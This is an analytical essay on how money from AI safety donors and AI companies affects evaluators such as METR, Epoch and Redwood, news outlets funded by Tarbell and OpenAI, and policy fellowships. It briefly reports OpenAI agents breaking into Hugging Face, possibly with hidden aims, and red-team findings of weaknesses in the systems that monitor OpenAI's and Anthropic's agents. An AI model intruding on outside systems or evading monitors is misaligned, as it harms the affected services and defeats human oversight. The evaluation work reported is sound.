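METR has made substantive criticisms of Anthropic, whereas its criticism would likely be rare or trivial if it were protecting the company. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's argument did not adequately support its conclusion that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

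METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR wrote a second review that accounted for them. METR published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would more likely have directed readers to the second.

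The November assessment revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports, which METR could compare only because it had access to the private one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

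METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and November, but both times accepted that the risk was low. A sceptic could say that such criticism embarrasses the company without obliging it to stop doing anything, though METR may simply have been right about the risk. A harder test of its independence would come if METR judged one of Anthropic's models too dangerous to use, and published that judgment while six of its staff still worked in Anthropic's offices.

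METR has also published findings that suit neither AI companies nor people who fear AI. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI tools. They took 19% longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but at the time a group that wanted to make AI look useful or frightening had little reason to publish that result.

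### Accenture and other ways of paying

A month before METR's team arrived, Anthropic had chosen a very different evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

Anthropic is paying for the work directly. It says the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that neither exists yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. No standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

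This arrangement fits badly with the rule Anthropic announced in October that evaluators should not depend on it financially. It is less clear how much Accenture depends on Anthropic. Even if Accenture received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the part of Accenture leading the work, is much smaller, and the contract could be a large share of its income. Accenture is also paid to help clients use AI, so it may not want to tell them that a model they have just adopted is unsafe.

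Some specialist evaluators also accept company money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging AI companies market rates and keeping staff with conflicts away from the relevant work, an approach modelled on established industries. A client can then punish an unwelcome finding by hiring someone else next time, but an evaluator with many paying clients does not have to rely on any one of them, or on a donor.

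Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, takes gifts that METR would refuse. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received no money directly from AI companies and had done no paid evaluations. It refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control. It doesn't own shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

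Transluce has the looser rule, but it shows what percentage of its income came from a source, which METR's donor page does not. A reader who sees that almost a third of Transluce's income came from Anthropic's staff can treat its verdicts on Anthropic with suitable caution. Transluce promises to publish what it receives from developers and their current employees, and METR refuses gifts from employees of the leading companies. But neither rule would reveal how much came from an outside shareholder like Tallinn, the kind of funder Bass complained about.

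### How financial auditors compare

Gyges argues that METR would break the rules for accountants. In the United States, an auditor, the staff involved in the audit and their immediate families may not own shares in a company the auditor audits. The lead partner has to hand over the audit after five years. Close personal relationships can also break the rules. In 2016 the accounting firm Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle charges that one of its partners had become too friendly with a client's finance chief, and that another auditor was romantically involved with a client's chief accountant.

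METR's disclosure of "strong social ties" is therefore more serious than it may sound. These ties wouldn't necessarily require all of METR to withdraw, although Gyges suggests they would. An accounting firm can often solve the problem by assigning different people, provided their managers don't have the same ties. This is harder for METR, whose roughly 35 people belong to one small professional community.

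METR is stricter about payment than accounting firms, whose audit clients pay them. The risks of that arrangement became notorious when Enron, an energy company that had hidden its debts, collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, so Andersen stood to lose far more than the audit fee if it upset Enron. Congress responded by banning auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for companies they audit, and by requiring a committee of outside directors to hire and oversee the auditor.

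| | Financial auditor in the US | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The company, under outside directors' supervision | Donors; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Anthropic, plus Accenture's own investment |
| Who gives access? | The company, which by law must have an audit if its shares trade publicly | Anthropic, by choice | Anthropic, by choice |
| Who controls publication? | The auditor writes the opinion and the company must file it | METR writes its conclusions; Anthropic can redact private evidence | No standard yet |

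Auditing rules can't directly settle Bass's complaint, because accounting firms live on fees rather than donations. The closest equivalent is US regulators' general test of whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgment. Applying that test to METR would require knowing how much of its income comes from people who own shares in Anthropic.

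### Redwood Research and OpenAI's agents

Redwood Research helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Its grant from Coefficient is about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024, even using the lower figure of $36 million. By that measure, Redwood depends on Coefficient far more clearly than METR does.

Here the donors own shares in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, the company under investigation. A harsh report might send customers to Anthropic, but it might also turn voters and legislators against the whole industry, so the effect on the donors' wealth is uncertain. Their belief that AI is dangerous gives them a clearer reason to want a harsh report.

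The effect of any bias would depend on what Redwood was claiming. OpenAI and Hugging Face can check their own computer logs to see whether the agents broke in. Judging what the agents were trying to achieve requires more interpretation, and an investigator who already expected AI systems to scheme might see a plan where another saw a series of accidents. Claims about the agents' goals therefore need closer scrutiny.

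According to METR's *Updates*, a Redwood employee and a METR employee also spent three weeks together in the autumn of 2026 attacking the system that OpenAI uses to catch its own agents misbehaving, and found "a number of novel vulnerabilities". OpenAI's engineers can check the findings by trying the same attacks, so the funding has little bearing on whether they are accurate.

In March, a METR employee spent three weeks doing similar work on Anthropic's systems and found "several novel vulnerabilities". If donors' shares made METR protect Anthropic, one would expect milder findings about Anthropic. The two summaries are similar, but they are too short to show which company's weaknesses were worse.

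The two groups are not fully independent checks on each other. Ryan Greenblatt, formerly Redwood's chief scientist, now appears on METR's staff list.

### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. More than 60 mathematicians helped write it. Epoch did not say then that OpenAI had paid for it. It first acknowledged OpenAI's support on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

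Tamay Besiroglu, who later left Epoch to start Mechanize, said Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time o3 launched. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. Some contributors had written problems without knowing that an AI company was paying for the work.

OpenAI also owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see most of them, along with their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see. OpenAI also controlled when the public learned of its role, which makes its funding of the test and its access to the answers harder to excuse.

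None of this shows that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch helped it. But a reader in December 2024 could not rule out that o3 had an unfair advantage, and only a test on problems OpenAI hadn't seen could have shown whether it did. The funder that kept its role secret was OpenAI, a customer of Epoch's. Philanthropists weren't involved in the arrangement, although one of them, Coefficient, supplies nearly all of Epoch's listed donations.

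After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and found that the model solved about 10% of the problems, less than half the share OpenAI had announced. Epoch noted that the results were not directly comparable, because the two tests used different sets of problems and OpenAI might have used more computing power. Epoch still published a much less flattering figure about a company that had paid it.

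## Journalism paid for by AI safety funders and AI companies

News readers often do not know who paid for a story, just as some of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath problems did not know who paid for that work. Since 2022, donors who worry about AI have paid dozens of journalists to cover it. OpenAI has given newsrooms a similar amount of money, mostly to help them use AI rather than report on it.

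### How the Tarbell Center works

Much of the donors' money for journalism goes through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gets nearly 90% of its recorded funding from Coefficient Giving. Tarbell's best-known programme is a one-year fellowship. According to its *Fellowship* page, fellows spend three months on a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, attend a week of talks and workshops, and then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine months. Host newsrooms have included CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows with at least seven years' experience earn up to $135,000.

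The Tarbell Fellowship advertised its 2025 places on the Effective Altruism Forum, offering up to $50,000. A notice there reaches people who already know about AI, but many of them also share the donors' concerns. Tarbell gives applicants a work test and an interview before they meet any newsroom, so editors choose among people Tarbell has already approved. Once a fellow arrives, the newsroom's own editors supervise the work.

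Tarbell also gives freelancers and staff writers grants of $1,000 to $20,000 to report a particular story for an established outlet. In summer 2026, it wanted proposals on six subjects, including leading AI companies, military uses of AI, jobs and China, according to SEJ's *DEADLINE* notice for environmental journalists. Tarbell has more influence over these stories than over its fellows'. It does not edit them, but it sets the subjects, and a panel of journalists assesses the proposals.

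Residencies give senior writers time for longer projects. Nathaniel Popper, a former New York Times technology correspondent, used one to research AI for six months before becoming an editor at Bloomberg. Another resident, Shakeel Hashim, turned his residency into Transformer, the publication on AI policy that Tarbell now publishes. Hashim had been a news editor at The Economist and run communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so his interest in the subject predated Tarbell's funding.

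In October 2026 Tarbell began a much larger grant programme for whole newsrooms and new media ventures. It aims to give away at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grants were $480,000 for "Machine Gods", a video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR, the US public radio network, and $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team. Tarbell's priorities for the remaining money include investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, and coverage of AI policy, jobs, China and AI's potential to transform society.

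*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell's earlier grants totalled about $400,000 over four years, so the new $10 million programme is about 25 times as large. Most of the new grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, but a few may be in the millions.

Such a grant can matter to a single team even when it is a tiny share of the recipient's budget. NPR has had a budget of roughly $300 million a year, and $250,000 is less than 0.1% of that. But on Tarbell's own pay scale, it would cover the salaries of two or three reporters for a year, which could be a large part of one small team. Losing the grant would affect that team's editor far more than NPR's chief executive.

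The "Machine Gods" grant also went to someone with close ties to Tarbell. Creative Writing News lists Newton on the panel that assesses Tarbell's small reporting grants, and he had worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, Platformer. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered with Platformer's editorial decisions. Newton and Roose had hosted a popular technology podcast and could easily have earned the grant on merit, but outsiders would have more reason to believe they did if they knew who had approved it.

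### Tarbell's rules and what they leave out

Crosson, Tarbell's founder and executive director, says there is a firewall between the donors and Tarbell, and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it supports. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000. It asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support, but a newsroom could forget to do so.

Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* page sets more detailed rules. Funders may not choose or review stories, and the publication must include a disclosure when it covers a funder. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover or in funds that specialise in AI. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly. The rules do not require disclosure of friendships, which is a gap in a field where reporters, researchers and funders may know one another socially.

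Transformer also states that it covers AI on the assumption that there is a "non-negligible chance" of systems that will radically reshape society, and that these could pose serious risks. Readers can take that view into account because it is disclosed. Someone reading a Tarbell fellow's story in Time isn't told about Tarbell's outlook, though Time's editors may not share it and are free to reject the story.

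None of these rules covers which people Tarbell selects. Tarbell promises on its website to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". But in a 2025 appeal for donations, it said newsrooms would probably fail to cover AI with enough urgency, partly because journalists were sceptical about AI risk. It attributed this scepticism mainly to how few journalists had looked closely at the evidence. Interviewers who believe that understanding AI makes people worry about it may mistake a well-informed sceptic for an uninformed one, even if they sincerely try to ignore applicants' opinions.

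In the same appeal, Tarbell set a goal of supporting 10,000 stories by 2030 and hoped that newsrooms would treat AI as at least as urgent as climate change. Tarbell was writing for donors who already worried about AI, so the appeal may exaggerate how much its staff want to change reporters' minds, but it shows what donors thought they were paying for. In a favourable review that Manifund reproduces, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, described part of Tarbell's work as sponsoring "article placement".

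Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell after several of its journalists had interviewed him. He commented that they had read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist. His testimony is useful because he could spot the errors, but he was also a source helping to fund reporters who might write about his organisation.

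In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over her part in the collapse of FTX. This shows that Tarbell will break with people in the same circle, but the money was only about 0.1% of what it has received, and a dispute with Coefficient would be a much harder test.

### OpenAI's complaint about NBC

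In October 2025 NBC News published a story by its Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's treatment of its critics. The story, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas in OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the subpoenas too broad and saw them as intimidation.

Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The groups in the story included the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. NBC added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor, which published Tani's report.

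Crosson replied that Tarbell never directs coverage and called it "telling" that OpenAI had attacked the reporting without addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company said that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, not to Tarbell. A spokesperson for Coefficient said it was not involved in coverage decisions.

OpenAI was right that NBC should have disclosed the funding from the start. A reader deciding how much sympathy to have for the Future of Life Institute would want to know that it had given money to the organisation paying the reporter. But the complaint gives little reason to doubt the story. An editor can ask to see the subpoenas, and several of the nonprofits could confirm that they had received one. Tani describes OpenAI as frustrated with the funding rather than the reporting.

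OpenAI reportedly did not mention Coefficient, which may be the more important donor. Coefficient gave Tarbell far more than the Future of Life Institute, which supplied less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded receipts. Coefficient's main donors have also set aside shares in Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, for charity. Either organization might welcome a critical story about OpenAI, but Tarbell could easily survive without the institute's money.

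It is hard to say how far back a newsroom should trace such a connection. A disclosure could accurately state that a charity funded the reporter's salary, that the charity's main funder relies on a couple, and that the couple transferred shares in a competitor to an unnamed nonprofit, but this would be of little use to most readers. A newsroom could instead name Tarbell and its largest donor, and link to a page with the other details.

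Semafor itself hosted a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani thought fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", including some critical of Anthropic, but advised editors to think twice before accepting reporters whose pay comes from a group with a point of view. An expert on nonprofit media ethics declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

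### Fellows' stories and The Argument

At about the same time, the conservative Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found, in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It noted that NBC had taken on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs, and that the number of Tarbell fellows had grown from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Crosson gave the Examiner the same assurance that fellows and newsrooms had complete autonomy.

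The review does not compare the fellows with anyone else. Most AI reporters often covered safety and regulation in 2025, and the Examiner itself observes that readers prefer negative headlines, which would give any reporter a reason to write them.

The topics it lists also give its theory little support. The fellows wrote about chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use. AI ethics researchers complain that the big donors neglect problems like these and focus on the risk of human extinction. Only one topic on the list, AI models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, is close to what those donors fear most. The donors may welcome any bad news about AI, but then almost any critical story would count as evidence of their influence.

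Given the layoffs, the funding is more likely to affect how much of a newsroom's journalism is about AI. When a newsroom is losing reporters and a funder pays for one who covers only AI, that share grows, even if each story is accurate and fair. The newsroom's editors might have chosen to spend the same money on a reporter covering schools.

The Examiner also looked at The Argument, a center-left publication that received $1 million from Open Philanthropy in June 2025. It pointed to articles The Argument published afterward, including "We need to be able to sue AI companies", "ChatGPT and the end of learning", and a favourable review of a book arguing that AI companies are risking human extinction.

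The best answer to this charge is that the grant's stated purpose was to fund journalism about "abundance, progress, and economic growth", a separate interest of Open Philanthropy's that often involves removing regulations. A funder can still influence coverage of subjects that a grant doesn't mention, because a publication that hopes for a renewal has reason to please the funder. But three articles are too few to show that this happened. Kelsey Piper, one of The Argument's first writers, had covered the dangers of AI at Vox for years before The Argument existed, so the grant isn't needed to explain the publication's interest in the subject.

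Better evidence would be a full list of The Argument's articles about AI, including those that favoured the industry, and the share of its budget that the $1 million covered.

### Writers with more than one patron

Freelance writers raise a different problem, because an editor may not know who else is paying them. In November 2026 ZeroHedge, a financial site with a history of publishing conspiracy theories, published a complaint that The New York Times had failed to disclose the writer Jasmine Sun's residency with the Omidyar Network and her grant from Tarbell. The accusation needs confirmation from Omidyar, Tarbell or the Times before anyone relies on it.

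Even if both ties are real, their dates matter. A grant that began after an article appeared could not have paid for it, although a writer who was already applying might have written it with the funder in mind. It also matters whether the writer told the editor about the ties, because if she did, the newspaper decided not to tell readers.

The two funders might push a writer in different directions. Most of Tarbell's money comes from donors concerned with extreme risks. Omidyar, a member of Humanity AI, puts more emphasis on present concerns and has also owned shares in Anthropic. A writer with several funders who disagree may be freer than one with a single funder, but readers can judge that only if they know who the funders are.

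### OpenAI's gifts to newsrooms

In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), Richard Tofel, who ran the business side of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, puts OpenAI's cash giving to US newsrooms over the last few years at $25 million, a large multiple of what Microsoft and Google have given. The total excludes some significant one-off gifts, and Anthropic had not yet started giving. Tarbell has received nearly the same amount, about $26 million, from all its funders since 2022, though it spends part of that on training and staff.

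Much of OpenAI's money for newsrooms goes through two nonprofits that support local news, the Lenfest Institute and the American Journalism Project. Tofel discloses that both have occasionally been his consulting clients.

| Programme | Who paid | Cash | Product credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenfest AI fellowships, 2024 | OpenAI and Microsoft, equally | $5 million | $5 million |
| Lenfest AI fellowships, 2026 | OpenAI | $5 million | $5 million |
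| American Journalism Project renewal, 2026 | OpenAI | $5 million | $3 million |

In the first round, each newsroom received $500,000 to employ an AI specialist for two years on projects meant to make local news financially sustainable, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). The first five newsrooms included The Seattle Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that OpenAI is paying for the second round alone.

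The American Journalism Project uses its grant for a studio that helps nonprofit newsrooms adopt AI. Its *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) describes this as an increasingly important part of the organization's work. OpenAI's Tom Rubin told Axios that such partnerships serve the company's mission and "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society" (*OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). That aim is respectable, but a company selling the technology would also want the public to believe it can benefit society.

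Axios also takes money from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI is funding 13 Axios local newsletters in a three-year deal* describes a reporter in Colorado who covers two counties alone. He used ChatGPT to draft a public records request about AI in policing, found that three files were missing from the reply, and had a second letter drafted, which got him the files the same day. The example shows why a newsroom would want the help, and how an outlet can come to depend on OpenAI for both money and tools. Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, began talking to AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, in late 2023, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

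Tofel generally opposes screening donors for their politics or business practices. He argues that a newsroom that refuses some donors invites doubt about whether it can cover them fairly, and seems to endorse the donors it accepts. He would have taken money from the Koch family's conservative foundations while he was at ProPublica. He still urges newsrooms to be "clear eyed" about OpenAI, though he does not object to how they are using the money.

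OpenAI's funding calls for particular caution because these newsrooms have to cover the company. It now supplies much more than its competitors do, so a newsroom that upset it could not easily replace the money. Product credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and they lead newsrooms to build their tools on its models, which makes leaving more expensive.

OpenAI's announcement of the first Lenfest round gives another reason. In it, Lenfest's chief executive, Jim Friedlich, said the fellowships would help newsrooms "explore, implement and advocate for AI business solutions". If Crosson had said that Tarbell's fellows would advocate for AI safety, critics would have quoted it against Tarbell. Friedlich was talking about business tools, and newsrooms use the money to hire technologists rather than reporters, but those technologists' colleagues still report on AI.

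One participant saw no sign of pressure. *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes how Werdmuller hired two AI fellows while he was ProPublica's senior director of technology. He is sceptical of much AI enthusiasm, and wrote that he never felt a need to abandon the newsroom's very careful approach. He has since left ProPublica, so he can speak more freely. But his evidence concerns how ProPublica used AI, not how the participating newsrooms covered OpenAI.

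Gifts are also a small part of the money moving between AI companies and publishers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's licensing agreement with the Journal's owner, News Corp, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, ten times the gifts Tofel counted. The New York Times sued OpenAI over its use of the paper's articles and would gain from winning. Comparisons between funded reporters and supposedly independent ones are complicated by the fact that the latter often work for companies with their own interests in AI.

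### Are donors worse than advertisers?

In the interview *Dick Tofel on Protecting Editorial Independence in Nonprofit Journalism* (Cattel, 2026), Tofel said donor-funded journalism is no more biased or inherently corrupt than journalism that depends on advertising. Professional newsrooms learned to keep advertisers away from editorial decisions, and he thinks the same rules adapt easily to donors. He is far more worried about government money, because legislators tend to expect something in return.

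The comparison with advertising is fair for a newsroom with hundreds of donors who give to its general budget, but less convincing when one donor pays for one subject. Advertisers rarely choose the reporter, and a newspaper that loses a car dealer's advertisements can sell the space to a supermarket. An AI team that loses Tarbell's grant has few other sources of funding.

The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports reporting around the world, is a useful comparison because its donors, who include Humanity AI, have different priorities. Its AI Accountability Fellowships give journalists up to about $20,000 for a long project on how governments and companies use AI, often in areas like welfare, policing and work.

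Both programmes let newsrooms keep editorial control but choose which people and projects to support. If funders affect coverage mainly by choosing subjects, Pulitzer fellows should write more about algorithms that governments already use, and Tarbell fellows should write more about AI companies and their newest models. Such a difference would not make either group's stories wrong. The comparison is limited because Pulitzer fellowships pay for particular projects, while Tarbell fellows cover daily news.

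### What researchers have found about funded news

The closest research concerns foundations that pay for international news. For *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed 74 people, including journalists and foundation staff. They found that foundations did not try to influence the content directly. But the funding encouraged journalists to produce longer stories that covered particular themes outside the main news agenda and could show some "impact". It also gave them new work besides journalism.

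This supports the idea that funders mainly influence the choice of subject. It is weaker evidence that they don't influence conclusions, because interviewees may not notice their own self-censorship or want to admit it. Foundations that fund international news are also less likely than funders of AI coverage to have a financial stake in what reporters cover.

Foundation money is becoming more common in newsrooms generally. More than half of the funders in a 2023 survey by Media Impact Funders, the Lenfest Institute and the research organisation NORC said they had increased their journalism grants over the previous five years. The Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, has since issued a free toolkit to help funders manage conflicts of interest, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*.

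### How to test whether the money changes the stories

A better study would examine the stories themselves. Researchers could collect all the AI stories Tarbell's fellows published during their placements, all those their colleagues on the same beat published in the same months, and the earlier work of both groups. They would then remove the bylines, outlets and funding disclosures and ask readers to code each story.

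The readers would record facts that leave little room for opinion, such as the main subject, whether the story mentions extinction or loss of human control, whom it quotes, and whether someone with an opposing view gets a reply. Two readers should code each story separately so that the researchers can see how often they agree. At the end, the readers should guess which stories came from fellows. If they guess much better than chance, the researchers have not hidden the authors' identities well enough.

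The earlier work matters because fellows may have differed from their colleagues before Tarbell paid them. Researchers can allow for this with a difference-in-differences calculation:

effect = (fellows' later share − fellows' earlier share) − (colleagues' later share − colleagues' earlier share)

Suppose the researchers measure the share of AI stories that mention a possible catastrophe, and get these invented results.

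| | Before the fellowship | During the fellowship | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| Colleagues | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

Comparing fellows with the other group only during the fellowship would show a gap of 15 points in how often they mentioned catastrophe. But 10 points of that gap existed beforehand, which suggests that Tarbell chose people who were already more interested in catastrophe. Only the remaining 5 points could be an effect of the fellowship. Both groups mentioned catastrophe more often once the fellowship began, perhaps because of events in the news.

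Those 5 points might come from the training course rather than a wish to please donors. The researchers could test this by looking at stories about Anthropic and Coefficient. Fellows who had become more worried about AI would be as hard on Anthropic as on OpenAI, while fellows afraid of upsetting donors would be gentler with Anthropic and avoid writing about Coefficient, unlike their colleagues in the same newsroom.

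Many fellows are early in their careers and have little previous work to compare. To help fill this gap, researchers could compare fellows with applicants who reached the newsroom interviews but did not get a place, particularly those who missed out for reasons unrelated to their reporting, such as a visa problem. Tarbell would have to share its records, with the applicants' permission.

The study would also need a lot of stories. To detect a rise from 20% to 30% reliably, researchers would need about 290 stories from each group if every story were independent. (This assumes the usual standards: an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm.) Stories by the same reporter tend to resemble each other, however. If each reporter wrote 20 stories and those stories were modestly similar, with a correlation of 0.1, the number needed would be almost three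 times as high:

290 × (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 841 stories, or about 42 reporters in each group

Tarbell had seven fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, and planned for 20 in 2026. Three years would therefore provide just about enough fellows for a simple comparison with their colleagues. Comparing their earlier work as well would require more fellows. A study of a single year's fellows could be too small to detect a difference.

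Coding individual stories would still miss the effect of an extra reporter. To measure that effect, researchers should count the AI stories a newsroom publishes before and after a fellow arrives, and compare the change with that at similar newsrooms without a fellow. They should also check whether coverage of other subjects falls.

The same method would work for OpenAI's gifts. Researchers could compare newsrooms' coverage of OpenAI before and after they joined the Lenfest programme with unsuccessful applicants' coverage over the same period. They would need to look for missing stories as well as favourable ones, for example by checking which newsrooms covered each of OpenAI's widely reported failures.

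## Policy groups, public campaigns and elections

Donors on both sides of the AI dispute pay for research and reporting, and also for election advertising, campaigns aimed at the public, and staff who advise legislators.

### Staff on loan to government

Congress has little AI expertise of its own. Irwin (2026) reports in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that, as late as October 2026, no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Many congressional offices will therefore accept a trained specialist if an organisation offers one for free.

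The Horizon Institute for Public Service teaches policy to people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's first funder, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy.

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen such fellows. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) lists where they worked. The three main allies on AI legislation of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain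 companies immediately.

Horizon describes itself as nonpartisan and takes no money from governments or companies, according to the directory fundsforNGOs. This policy excludes donations from Anthropic, but not from people who own Anthropic shares. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* page, compiled from tax returns, lists about $30 million in gifts between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave 39% of it directly. Another 59% came through charities that manage donor-advised funds, so the original donors are unknown. Moskovitz and Tuna could therefore have supplied between about 40% and 98% of the total.

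Fellows write briefings and suggest witnesses, so they can influence which problems a busy office notices, even though they can't vote and a senator can ignore their advice. Researchers could measure this influence by comparing the bills and hearings produced over the following two years by offices that got a fellow and offices that asked for one but didn't get one.

In December 2023 Politico reported that companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Horizon has continued its programme, and a notice at Rutgers University invites applications from people who can start work by August 2027.

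### RAND, Georgetown and the White House

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Its fourth section required companies building the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Politico found that staff at the RAND Corporation had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for that section.

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND about the story (2024). He pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress about six weeks earlier. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million that year for work on AI risks, and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, sat on Horizon's board.

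Cruz's letter called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, which it has never been, and described Matheny as a current member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, although he had left the trust in December 2023. The overlap between the testimony and the order is easier to check, and is good evidence that RAND influenced the policy. It doesn't show that the donors influenced RAND, which might have made the same recommendations without them.

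RAND's spokesman replied that its job is to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND later said Matheny had no part in writing the order. CryptoRank reports that at a staff meeting that October, a RAND employee said the tie to Open Philanthropy might damage RAND's reputation for objectivity.

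President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The funding continued and included the gift for RAND's Canary project.

Matheny had earlier worked in the Biden White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how he brought in Ben Buchanan from a Georgetown University centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, a policy Anthropic later urged Trump to keep.

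Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. The first chip limits date from October 2022, when Anthropic was a small company that had not yet released a product, so the policy is hard to see as a favour to its investors. Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

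### What each side spent in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, Leading the Future and Public First, spent most of the AI money in the 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which Anthropic supports, wants stronger safeguards. AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

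Figures for each side are less certain, because the available counts cover different dates and kinds of spending.

| Group | Raised or pledged | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $140 million by its own count in April; $75.8 million reported by its super PACs by July | $24.7 million by July, then about $10 million on the general election |
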